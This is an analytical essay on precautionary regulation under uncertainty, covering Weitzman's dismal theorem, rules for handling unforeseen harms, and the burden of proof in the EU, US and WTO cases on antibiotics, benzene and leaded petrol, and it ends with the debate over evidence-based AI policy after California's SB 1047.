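People who disagree about whether to restrict the additive may differ over how likely the harm is or how much caution it deserves. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people cannot give precise probabilities and think they should assume unfavourable ones. Others would give bad outcomes extra weight even if they knew the exact probabilities.

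An official can tell these two kinds of caution apart by asking what people would do if the probability were known to be exactly 2 per cent. Someone who was cautious only because the range of probabilities was wide should stop supporting the restriction, since 2 per cent is below the threshold of 3.1 per cent. Someone who gives a small chance of disaster twice its usual weight has a threshold of about 1.6 per cent and should still support it. Better monitoring could remove the first person's reason for caution by narrowing the range, but it would not remove the second person's.

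The quality of the monitoring, the chance of a blind spot, the safety of the substitute and the share of the damage that a restriction would prevent are all questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them yet. If the manufacturer puts the probability at 1.1 per cent and a critic puts it at 9.5 per cent, they can disagree about the restriction even if they agree on every question of value.

They could also agree on 5.3 per cent and still disagree about the restriction. At that probability, it is worthwhile only if the possible damage is more than about $120 million a year. Scientists can estimate how many people would fall ill, but how much a government should spend to prevent each illness is a value judgement. People also rely on values when they decide how much weight to give the pessimistic end of the range, whether a harm is unacceptable, and whether any benefit could make up for it.

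Choosing the top of the range involves both kinds of judgement. As Hopster notes, writers on precaution generally agree that a feared catastrophe must be plausible, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Whether a scenario could happen is a question of fact, but how much support it needs before an official includes it depends partly on how bad it would be to leave out a real danger. If the official in charge of the additive publishes the 9.5 per cent figure separately from the decision rule, a manufacturer can challenge the figure by testing the monitoring. Such a test cannot settle a minister's objection that $5 million is too much to spend on a 5.3 per cent chance of harm.

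## Allowing for harms without a known limit and harms nobody has foreseen

The action threshold for the food additive was based on a possible loss of $200 million a year. People may dispute that figure, but the loss has some limit because only so many people eat the additive. For a few harms, nobody can state a limit. As the loss in the formula grows, the threshold falls towards zero, until almost any precaution looks worth its cost. The formula also fails for harms nobody has thought of, because there is no loss or probability to put into it.

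### How an expected loss can become infinite

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a result about unlimited losses that he called the dismal theorem. The theorem combines a fact about learning from limited data with an assumption about how much people mind becoming poor.

Suppose changes in a society's consumption follow a bell curve. If economists knew the curve's spread exactly, they would put the chance of a fall six standard deviations below average at about one in a billion. But they have to estimate the spread from past data, which contain few disasters or none. After ten observations, the true spread could easily be larger than the estimate. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a different curve, Student's t, on which the chance of the same fall is roughly 1 in 10,000. More data reduce that chance,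 but with any finite amount the curve keeps a fat tail, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about the spread produces a fat tail with almost any starting curve.

A standard assumption in economics is that a given loss hurts more the less people have. One common formula scores life on a fraction c of today's consumption as a loss of 1/c, which grows without limit as c approaches zero. A fall to a tenth of today's level scores 10, and a fall to a hundredth scores 100.

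The expected loss is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by its probability. In the table, a fall to a tenth has a 1 per cent chance. The last three columns show what each level adds to the expected loss if every further tenfold fall is 100, 10 or 5 times rarer than the one before.

| Consumption falls to | Score | 100 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
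| 1/100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Total for all levels** | | **0.11** | **no limit** | **no limit** |

If each level is only ten times rarer than the last, the rarity exactly offsets the higher score and the total grows for ever. In Weitzman's model the deeper levels become rarer by a smaller and smaller factor, which must eventually drop below ten, so the total is infinite however much data economists have. (Strictly, his theorem concerns the expected value of one more unit of consumption in the future, which grows even faster than the scores here.)

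Weitzman does not believe that anyone would pay an infinite amount. He makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would give up to reduce the risk of losing everything. The answer then depends on that value, which nobody knows how to measure. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life on Earth, and people value avoiding it at 1,000 times their yearly consumption. By his formula, they should give up 83 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. The figure is 33 per cent if they value avoiding it at 100 times their yearly consumption, which is roughly what studies find for a single human life, and 98 per cent at 10,000 times.

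### Whether the theorem needs special assumptions

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem holds only under special conditions. A fat tail alone does not meet them, since all three columns of the table have fat tails and the first still has a finite total. The tail must be very fat, or people must be extremely averse to poverty, and the score must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks this last condition is unrealistic, because it implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision had a million zeros after the decimal point.

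He also looked for very fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 70 per cent, his estimate implies that each further tenfold fall is about 230 times rarer, far above the factor of ten at which the total in the table becomes infinite. But the estimate is very uncertain. If it were two standard errors lower, the factor would be about 7, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country in ruins can also trade with and get aid from its neighbours, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed at once.

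*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. Weitzman accepts that economists can easily remove the infinity by capping the score or cutting off the tail, but argues that the answer then depends heavily on where they put the cap or the cut, and they have little evidence for choosing. He adds that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm. He compares this to buying fire insurance when two experts disagree about whether a house needs it.

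The insurance argument is reasonable when the possible loss is finite. If the loss is infinite, the argument is too strong, because a one-in-a-million credence in the fat-tailed model would decide the policy just as a 50 per cent credence would. The dispute is therefore about whether the score should have a limit.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing the theorem's critics. Some say that even if the first unit saved for the future has infinite value, the total worth saving need not be infinite. Millner agrees only if people have a certain way of passing wealth on, and he adds that most climate policies leave some chance of catastrophe. Others dispute the fat tail, arguing that a different neutral prior would remove it and that physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner accepts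 both points but thinks that a finite amount of warming could still reduce consumption to zero. The usual economic models rule this out only because they assume that some of the economy would survive even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood.

Millner finds the third criticism, which is about the score itself, convincing. Adding a small constant to c gives the score a maximum. If the loss is 1/(c + 0.1) instead of 1/c, no outcome can score more than 10, and the fattest tail in the table has a total of 0.07. With 0.001 in place of 0.1, the total is 0.57. Both totals are finite, but the second is about eight times the first, so Weitzman's complaint about sensitivity is still partly valid. Millner replies that the constant need not be arbitrary. Above a certain size it hardly affects the result, and choosing it amounts to deciding how bad the end of civilisation would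 be, an ethical question that economists had avoided.

Millner shows that even if each person's score has a maximum, society's total can be infinite, because a tiny minority with an extreme aversion to risk can dominate the sum. Formulas based on consumption per person leave out how many people the catastrophe kills.

An official can check whether all this matters for a particular decision without resolving it. Nordhaus describes planners deciding how close to a fault line people may build. Considering only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, they settle on 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis with earthquakes ten times rarer, then a hundred times rarer. If the answer stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the policy depends on how rare an earthquake they choose to consider, and they should tell whoever makes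 the final decision.

### Expecting surprises because there have been surprises

The harms discussed so far are ones that somebody has identified. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, consider decision-makers who know they have probably overlooked something. They cannot assign a probability to a hazard they have not thought of, but if projects of a certain kind have gone wrong before in ways nobody had considered, they can reasonably expect that the next one might too.

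Unforeseen harms matter most when one option is well understood and the other is not. An analysis of known risks will be about right for the first option. If most surprises are bad, the same analysis will underestimate the harm from the second, which biases the choice towards the poorly understood option. Grant and Quiggin see the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb that corrects this bias.

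Some invented figures illustrate the model. A project would bring benefits of $10 million. The official knows of a 20 per cent chance that it will do $20 million of damage, expects a net gain of $6 million, and approves it. But the project may be of a more dangerous kind that has never occurred to the official, with a 20 per cent chance of doing $200 million of damage. In that case the expected result is a net loss of $30 million. A study costing $1 million would show which kind it is.

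Grant and Quiggin's strong rule excludes any option open to bad surprises when a safe alternative exists. Here the official rejects the project and gains nothing. The rule also forbids the study, because the official might spend $1 million on it and then have to abandon the project. Grant and Quiggin find this perverse and propose a modified rule that allows an option open to surprises if a fallback keeps the possible loss below the expected gain. The official can then pay for the study, approve the project if it proves to be the ordinary kind, and otherwise abandon it, losing only the $1 million.

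The table shows the average result of each approach, in millions of dollars, for someone who knew how likely the dangerous kind was.

| Chance that the project is the dangerous kind | Approve on known risks | Strong rule | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 30% | −4.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | −26.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Ordinary expected utility does best when the chance is below about 3 per cent, because the study then wastes money. Between 3 and 83 per cent, the modified rule does best. The strong rule beats ordinary analysis above 17 per cent, but it beats the modified rule only when the project is very likely to be dangerous. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that the modified rule beats the strong rule whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not.

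The official cannot look up the right row of the table, because the chance concerns a hazard that the official has not imagined. The official has to rely on past experience instead. Under Grant and Quiggin's definition, induction supports the claim "there are hazards I have not considered" if the claim was true at least once and the decision-maker never found it to be false. Nobody can show that they had considered every hazard, so a single past surprise is enough to support the claim. But to choose between the rules, the official needs to know how often surprises happen, and the counts of safety problems among new medicines are a better guide to that than the fact that surprises happen at all.

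The modified rule also depends on the study, because a fallback is useful only if somebody notices the harm in time to use it. Grant and Quiggin assume that the study always detects a dangerous project. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, and the project has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, the modified rule loses an average of $1.3 million, which is worse than rejecting the project outright.

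### Planning for discoveries that nobody can describe

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask whether people can plan for "awareness growth", their term for coming to see possibilities one had not considered. One example is based on Australia in the 1920s, where a moth was a possible remedy for prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Their imagined conservationist asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that it will eat native plants instead. The real moth destroyed the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests did great damage.

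Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can often predict that they will become aware of something new, even though they cannot predict what it will be. The novelty and complexity of a decision are signs of this, especially if decisions of similar complexity have surprised them before.

They doubt that anyone can set a rule in advance for how thinking of a new possibility should change existing beliefs. Suppose a man has noticed his partner and his friend meeting in secret, and thinks they are either having an affair or simply close friends. Then it occurs to him that they may be planning a surprise party for him. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship, although he has learned no new facts. An official may likewise find that a new possibility changes the odds between the old ones, so a fixed formula for updating those odds would be unreliable.

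Steele and Stefánsson still think that people can evaluate an option while expecting surprises. They discuss solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the necessary scale and most of its side effects are unknown, but someone could reasonably estimate, roughly, that it would do more good than harm. They point out that unknown effects could make it either much better or much worse than it looks. Novelty therefore widens the range of possible results, but it is not in itself a reason to expect a worse result on average.

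DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is much less confident about such estimates. He argues that people should represent possibilities they have not thought of by a set of probability estimates, and call one option better only if it does better on every estimate in the set. The possibilities people do think of are a biased sample and so a poor guide to the rest. People tend to think of reasons why acting would help when they are eager to act, and of reasons why it would backfire when they are nervous.

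His rule can leave the official without an answer about the additive. At a 5.3 per cent probability of harm, the restriction saves an average of $3.4 million a year more than it costs. If unforeseen effects could change that by up to $10 million in either direction, the true figure is between a loss of $6.6 million and a gain of $13.4 million, so neither option is better on every estimate. The options are not equally good either. If they were, making the restriction $1 million cheaper would settle the choice, but the range would still include both losses and gains.

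DiGiovanni writes about people who want to judge an action by all its effects on everyone into the distant future. He accepts that estimates for smaller problems are often precise enough to act on. A food regulator is responsible for one population's health over some decades, so unforeseen effects may change the figure by much less than $10 million. If they could change it by no more than $2 million, the restriction would still be better on every estimate. When the options are incomparable, the official has to choose by some other rule, such as judging each option by the probability least favorable to it.

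### Whether unforeseen benefits cancel unforeseen harms

DiGiovanni argues that an official who doesn't know whether surprises will be mostly good or mostly bad cannot conclude that the two are equally likely and leave both out of the calculation. His argument applies equally to the assumption that surprises will be mostly bad. Grant and Quiggin take that assumption as a premise, and the studies of new medicines cannot confirm it, because they counted later safety problems but not later benefits.

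We have some reason to expect bad surprises from commercial products in particular. Companies look hard for uses they can sell but have much less incentive to look for harms, and European research funding has also favored finding uses over finding harms. By the time a product reaches the market, its makers have probably found a larger share of its benefits than of its harms.

Surprises that are equally likely to be good or bad do not cancel out if they are large enough. Under the 1/c formula, an even chance of gaining or losing half of all consumption raises the average loss score from 1 to 1.33. If the gain or loss is only 1 per cent, the score rises by 0.01 per cent. The objection that good and bad surprises cancel out is therefore nearly right for products that can affect only a small part of people's welfare.

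The value of an unforeseen effect often depends largely on what happens after people discover it. Suppose a product is equally likely to have an unforeseen benefit or an unforeseen harm, worth $10 million a year either way, and people discover which it is after ten years. A benefit continues for another 30 years and is worth $400 million in total. If withdrawing the product stops the harm, the harm costs only $100 million, so the average is a gain of $150 million, which is a reason to try the product. If the harm lasts a total of 40 years even if the product is withdrawn, the average is zero. If it lasts a century, the average is a loss of $300 million. The gain also depends on monitoring that can detect the harm, because people won't withdraw a product for harm they don't know about.

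### Which cases justify an allowance

Weitzman's comparison of climate change with other possible disasters shows when ordinary analysis should be enough. An asteroid could do unlimited damage, but astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to estimate the probability fairly well. A large possible loss is therefore not by itself a reason to add an allowance for what is unknown.

Novelty is a better reason for caution, if the product is new in a way that matters. Weitzman worries less about genetically modified crops than about greenhouse gases, because natural mutation has already produced countless combinations of genes and the plants that survive in the wild are the ones that outcompeted the rest. He admits that this may be little more than intuition. For carbon dioxide he has measurements, which show that its concentration rose by 25 parts per million in the ten years before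 he wrote, more than in any thousand-year period of the previous 800,000 years. Novelty should also count only where the options differ in it. If a product's likely substitute is just as new, caution about the unknown favours neither.

A new product that reaches few people, or that officials can withdraw before it does much damage, needs little or no allowance. The case for an allowance is much stronger when exposure is widespread, because no unaffected population or ecosystem is left to fall back on, and stronger still when the exposure persists. By the estimates Weitzman cites, about 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after 100 years, and 20 per cent after 1,000, so stopping emissions would not quickly stop the warming. Brief exposure can also do irreversible damage. Withdrawing DES protected later pregnancies but could not help daughters already exposed. Precautions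 can be irreversible too, and officials should count that against them. Weitzman gives the example of heavy investment in clean energy that may prove partly unnecessary.

A frightening story justifies an allowance only if there is some reason to believe it. Poor monitoring does not justify an allowance if the official has already used the low probability of detection to calculate the chance of harm.

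An official who can't put a figure on unforeseen harm can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. After a year in which good monitoring finds no harm, the additive has a 1.1 per cent chance of being harmful. The restriction then costs $5 million a year and prevents an expected $1.8 million of damage a year. To justify it, the official would have to believe that it also prevents an average of $3.2 million a year more in unforeseen harm than it causes. That is hard to believe of an additive that closely resembles dozens of older ones and that shops could stop selling within weeks. It would be easier to believe of a new kind of chemical that was already in most rivers and took centuries to break down.

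## Deciding who must supply evidence and how much is enough

An official can calculate that a restriction is worthwhile and still lack the legal power to impose it. Laws on hazardous products specify who must supply evidence and how strong it must be. If monitoring has found no harm but had little chance of detecting any, neither side can prove much, and these rules alone may decide whether the product is restricted.

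### Approval before sale and control after it

Europeans who think a product on the market is dangerous usually have to demonstrate the danger themselves. The official summary in EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. Companies have to supply studies and get approval before they can sell these. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains that the law treats such products as dangerous "unless and until businesses do the scientific work" to show they are safe.

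Suppose a company may sell a new food additive only if it shows that the probability of serious harm is below 2 per cent. If the prior is 10 per cent, as before, a year of good tests that detect no harm lowers the probability to 1.1 per cent, so the company can sell the additive. With poor tests, the same result lowers it only to 9.5 per cent, which is too high for the sale to be allowed.

Now suppose the additive is already on sale, and an official who wants to restrict it must show that harm is more likely than not. The official fails with either set of tests, because even 9.5 per cent is far below 50. When the probability of harm is between 2 and 50 per cent, the outcome depends only on who has the burden of proof. Neither threshold has much to do with the 3.1 per cent at which restricting the additive started to save more than it cost.

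The burden of proof also affects what a company gains by looking for harm. A study that detects 90 per cent of harms has a 9 per cent chance of finding one in this additive. If a company already sells the additive, it would pay for the study, run a 9 per cent risk of losing the product, and gain little if the study found nothing. If it needs approval first, it cannot sell without the study and has a 91 per cent chance of selling with it. Requiring approval before sale therefore gives companies a reason to run good tests, as long as the regulator can tell a good test from a poor one.

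Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides. A drug company carries both. The European Union's REACH regulation divides them for ordinary industrial chemicals. Under its rule of "no data, no market", a company must register a substance, with information about its properties and hazards, before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. Authorities who want to restrict the substance still have to make the case against it.

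Approval before sale does not reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. The FDA approved DES, as it did many newer medicines that later needed boxed warnings. A rule requiring companies to follow the children of treated women for twenty years before approval could have revealed the harm from DES, but it would also have kept every other new drug for pregnant women off the market for that long.

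### Antibiotics in animal feed

In 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew its approval of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. Scientists had not established whether this danger was real or how serious it was.

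The drug company Pfizer challenged the ban, and in 1999 a judge refused to suspend it while the case went on. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he reasoned that nobody could rule out the danger, and that if it was real, doctors might lose medicines they needed.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. The companies involved had complained that the Council was demanding zero risk, according to the court's press release, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The court accepted that demanding zero risk would be unlawful. Nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed poses no present or future risk, so a zero-risk rule would forbid them all. The legal commentary *Precautionary Principle* quotes the court as saying that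 a precautionary measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk".

But the court held that officials may act before the harm appears and without conclusive evidence that the risk is real. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the claim that the risk exists. Officials should get as thorough a scientific assessment as circumstances allow, but may act without a full one if it would take years of research. They can then decide what level of risk is unacceptable, considering how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear late. Judges intervene only if officials make an obvious error, misuse their powers or clearly exceed their discretion.

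This test allows action against a harm that nobody has observed only if there is a scientific reason to expect it. The court required more than conjecture but not conclusive proof, and did not say how much support within that wide range is adequate. An official who suspected the food additive only because a tenth of similar additives had proved harmful would be in a weaker position than the Council was, because the official would have a probability but no account of how this additive might make people ill.

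### Benzene and the demand for a significant risk

American workplace law requires more evidence. Stevens (1980) wrote the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene, an industrial liquid that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the amount it allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had very little evidence of leukaemia at or below 10. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could achieve.

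Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a danger at these levels. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where the usual rate would have produced 0.2. The three appeared never to have breathed more than 2 to 9 parts per million. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 900. But all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures, so the researchers did not regard their result as proof.

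Finding no leukaemia deaths would also have shown little, because a group of this size would have none 82 per cent of the time at the usual death rate and 67 per cent of the time at twice that rate. Industry studies showed no additional leukaemia below 10 parts per million, but OSHA refused to accept them as proof of a safe level. OSHA was right to refuse if those studies were as small as Dow's.

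Stevens nevertheless ruled that OSHA could not make industry prove safety. He wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that the existing level was at least more likely than not to pose a "significant risk", which it had not tried to do.

OSHA objected that it would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens replied that the agency did not need an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, and lower the limit if the tests showed that its assumptions were wrong. For example, he considered a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant, but thought a one in a thousand chance of dying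 from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be.

Even the industry's estimate came fairly close to the higher figure. An industry witness had calculated that benzene at current levels would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years, or about 1 worker in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA expected employers to spend more than $450 million at the start and $34 million a year afterwards. If the witness was right, the yearly costs alone came to at least $100 million for each death prevented.

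The phrase "more likely than not" is ambiguous when the harm itself is uncertain. Suppose a chemical has a 5 per cent chance of killing one in 50 of the workers who breathe it, and is otherwise harmless. Each worker then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it, which a reasonable person might call a significant risk. An agency that only had to show a significant risk could therefore succeed, but one that had to show that the chemical probably kills people would lose, because the chemical is 95 per cent likely to be harmless. For harms that monitoring cannot observe, the choice between these readings matters more than the exact definition of "significant".

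Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion about the burden of proof. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, wrote that it placed "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". He argued that scientists often cannot measure the size of a risk, and that the government would then be powerless to act even if the risk later proved considerable.

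In 1985 the Secretary of Labor applied this test to cottonseed mills and found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. Medical experts had agreed that dust in these mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills, where many workers had developed a disabling lung disease. The experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance of cottonseed workers, partly to collect the missing evidence.

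### Lead that nobody could trace to cars

The benzene ruling contrasts with an earlier D.C. Circuit ruling on leaded petrol, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The case concerned a law that allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol in steps, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm and had to consider the harm from lead in petrol separately from the harm from all other lead.

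No monitoring system could have supplied that proof. Adults absorbed about 20 to 30 micrograms of lead a day from food, and some children also ate flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from. The EPA had tried to identify the amount of airborne lead that would endanger health and concluded that this was virtually impossible. It then considered petrol's contribution to people's total lead exposure instead.

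The court upheld the limits by five votes to four. A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law about endangerment allows officials to act before anyone is harmed. The EPA also had evidence for each step of its argument: lead is toxic at high concentrations, people absorb it from the air, and cars produced about 90 per cent of airborne lead. The companies essentially accepted all this but disputed how much of the lead from cars reached people's blood.

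An official who cannot observe a harm directly can use the same method by breaking the path from product to injury into steps and measuring each one. It would have been less useful for DES because nobody knew the steps.

The two rulings are closer than their outcomes suggest. The EPA interpreted "will endanger" as requiring a significant risk, and it found one. OSHA relied on a general presumption about carcinogens and did not find a significant risk from benzene at 10 parts per million. The important difference is that the D.C. Circuit let the EPA judge an uncertain risk from incomplete evidence, whereas the main opinion in the benzene case required OSHA to find that a significant risk was more likely than not. The law on fuel additives also required the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not endanger health as much or more.

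American agencies now have less freedom to interpret such laws. The D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", although the court also thought the plain meaning supported the agency. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. An agency that wants to act before harm appears therefore depends more on whether the legislature clearly gave it that power.

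### Provisional measures in trade law

Food safety rules can also keep out imports, so the World Trade Organization limits them through its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS), which covers human, animal and plant health. Governments normally need sufficient scientific evidence to maintain such a rule. Article 5.7 makes an exception, with four conditions:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
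- The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Article 5.7 suits hidden harms better than a rule based on who has proved what, because it requires the government to seek the missing evidence. A government that restricts an additive and then just waits does not meet its conditions.

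It is less clear how long a "reasonable period" can be when a disease takes twenty years to appear. The European Commission argues that a provisional measure can stay in place until the science improves, rather than until a fixed date. The period includes time to finish the research and assess the results, but governments should not use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse long delays. On this view, a government could restrict an additive for twenty years while researchers followed the people who had eaten it. If no known method could detect the harm, the restriction might in practice become permanent, which is hard to reconcile with calling it provisional.

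Article 5.7 can also cover a product with a long record. In a dispute over hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that evidence once thought sufficient can become insufficient if new findings cast doubt on earlier conclusions. The doubt has to come from a new finding, so the mere possibility that monitoring missed something would probably not be enough.

### What can trigger precaution in the European Union

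In 2000, the European Commission published guidance on when it would invoke the precautionary principle. Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If the scientists cannot determine the risk with enough certainty, politicians decide whether the possible danger is acceptable. They should not cite the lack of a numerical probability or of proof about cause and effect as a reason to do nothing. A minority scientific opinion counts if the scientists who hold it are credible.

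The guidance directly addresses delayed harm. If an illness appears ten or twenty years after exposure, officials can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure. They should count these later effects when they judge whether a measure is proportionate, because almost any restriction will seem excessive if they consider only the illnesses expected this year.

The European Commission also distinguishes precaution from the safety margins that scientists include in their assessments, which helps officials avoid counting the same caution twice. If data are missing, a precautionary measure should be similar in kind and extent to those already in force for comparable products with complete data. For instance, a regulator could not ban a poorly studied sweetener if it had set only a maximum dose for a similar one with a known danger.

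Where a product does not need approval before sale, the guidance allows officials to place the burden of proof on the producer in particular cases, but not as a general rule. The Wingspread statement would place that burden on whoever proposes an activity. Most experts do not think precaution requires this, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015).

The table applies each test to two products. Both are poorly monitored, and nobody has reported harm from either. For the second product, scientists have evidence of a way it could injure people.

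| Test | Poor monitoring only | Poor monitoring and a plausible mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| EU court, antibiotics | No restriction | Restriction allowed if the data give the risk adequate support |
| US Supreme Court, benzene | No restriction | Restriction allowed only if a significant risk is more likely than not |
| US appeals court, leaded petrol | No restriction | Restriction allowed if the agency reasonably finds a significant risk |
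| WTO, Article 5.7 | Probably no restriction | Provisional restriction allowed while the government seeks evidence |
| European Commission guidance | Research, but probably no restriction | Restriction allowed if proportionate |

None of these tests clearly allows an official to restrict a product just because monitoring is poor. A comparison of expected losses can therefore favor a restriction that the tests may not allow. With poor monitoring, the additive's chance of being harmful was three times the level at which the restriction became worthwhile, but nearly all of that probability came from the record of similar additives.

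Courts could reduce the conflict by accepting such records as scientific evidence. The benzene case offers limited support for this. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the limit was invalid, but he would not rule out findings that rested partly on general policies, as long as OSHA had properly adopted them. An agency could publish the failure rate for a class of products and state what rate would justify a restriction. Companies could then challenge the class and the figures before any particular product was at stake.

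### Whether producers should carry the burden

The best reason to make producers supply the evidence is that they know the most about their products and control much of the data, as the makers of leaded petrol did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left consumers less able to make an informed choice. If officials have to prove harm, a company with damaging results benefits from keeping them private.

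A company may benefit from never writing down the dangers of its products. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help an opposing lawyer in court. The paper concludes that companies will tend to avoid recording dangers unless the law requires them to. Lawsuits can therefore discourage companies both from selling harmful products and from finding out which products are harmful.

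Fairness is another reason to make producers supply the evidence. Someone has to bear the uncertainty, and Marshall objected in the benzene case that it fell on workers, whom the law was meant to protect. Producers earn money from a product and can include the cost of tests in its price. Workers and consumers often do not know that they are exposed to a product whose safety is uncertain.

Opponents are right that nobody can prove safety if "safety" means no risk at all. OSHA's policy on carcinogens came close to requiring such proof, because it presumed that any exposure was dangerous and few studies could show the absence of even a tiny risk. Drug regulators instead specify trials and accept some remaining risk. A law can set a standard that producers are able to meet, such as showing that the probability of serious harm is below 2 per cent, or that a study large enough to find a doubled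 risk did not find one.

Cost is a more serious objection. If tests cost $10 million, a product that earns $20 million a year pays for them in six months, but one that earns $500,000 a year takes twenty years. Small companies and products with few users may disappear even though no one has found the products dangerous. REACH reduces this problem by requiring more data as the quantity sold increases. That is sensible when harm depends on how many people are exposed, but it can miss a very toxic substance made in small amounts.

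Approval requirements can also protect old products from safer competitors. If only new additives need tests, manufacturers have a reason to keep using an older one that nobody has tested properly. A legislature can avoid this by also requiring data on old products by a deadline.

Making a producer responsible for the evidence does not ensure that the evidence is reliable, because a careless safety trial favours the producer. It therefore makes sense for the producer to pay for the research and for the regulator to approve its design or choose who carries it out.

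These arguments support a duty to produce evidence much more strongly than a duty to persuade. If a test exists, the producer can usually run it more cheaply than anyone else. If no test could reveal the harm, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, and requiring proof of harm amounts to permission. The official must then decide openly, by weighing the estimated probability of harm against the consequences of a mistaken ban or a mistaken approval.

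### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Legislators and researchers have had the same argument about AI. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. He wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had said there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties.

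Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent people from obtaining it. They also argue that good results can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. Weak evidence may justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to introduce process rules immediately. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. They expect the burden on companies to be light, partly because leading developers have already promised some of these steps, but they do not estimate the cost.

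After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that policy should draw on simulations, predictions and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The example is easy because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands advanced AI. They also cite the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, in which early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. They too recommend rules that generate evidence, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence should come before substantive limits.

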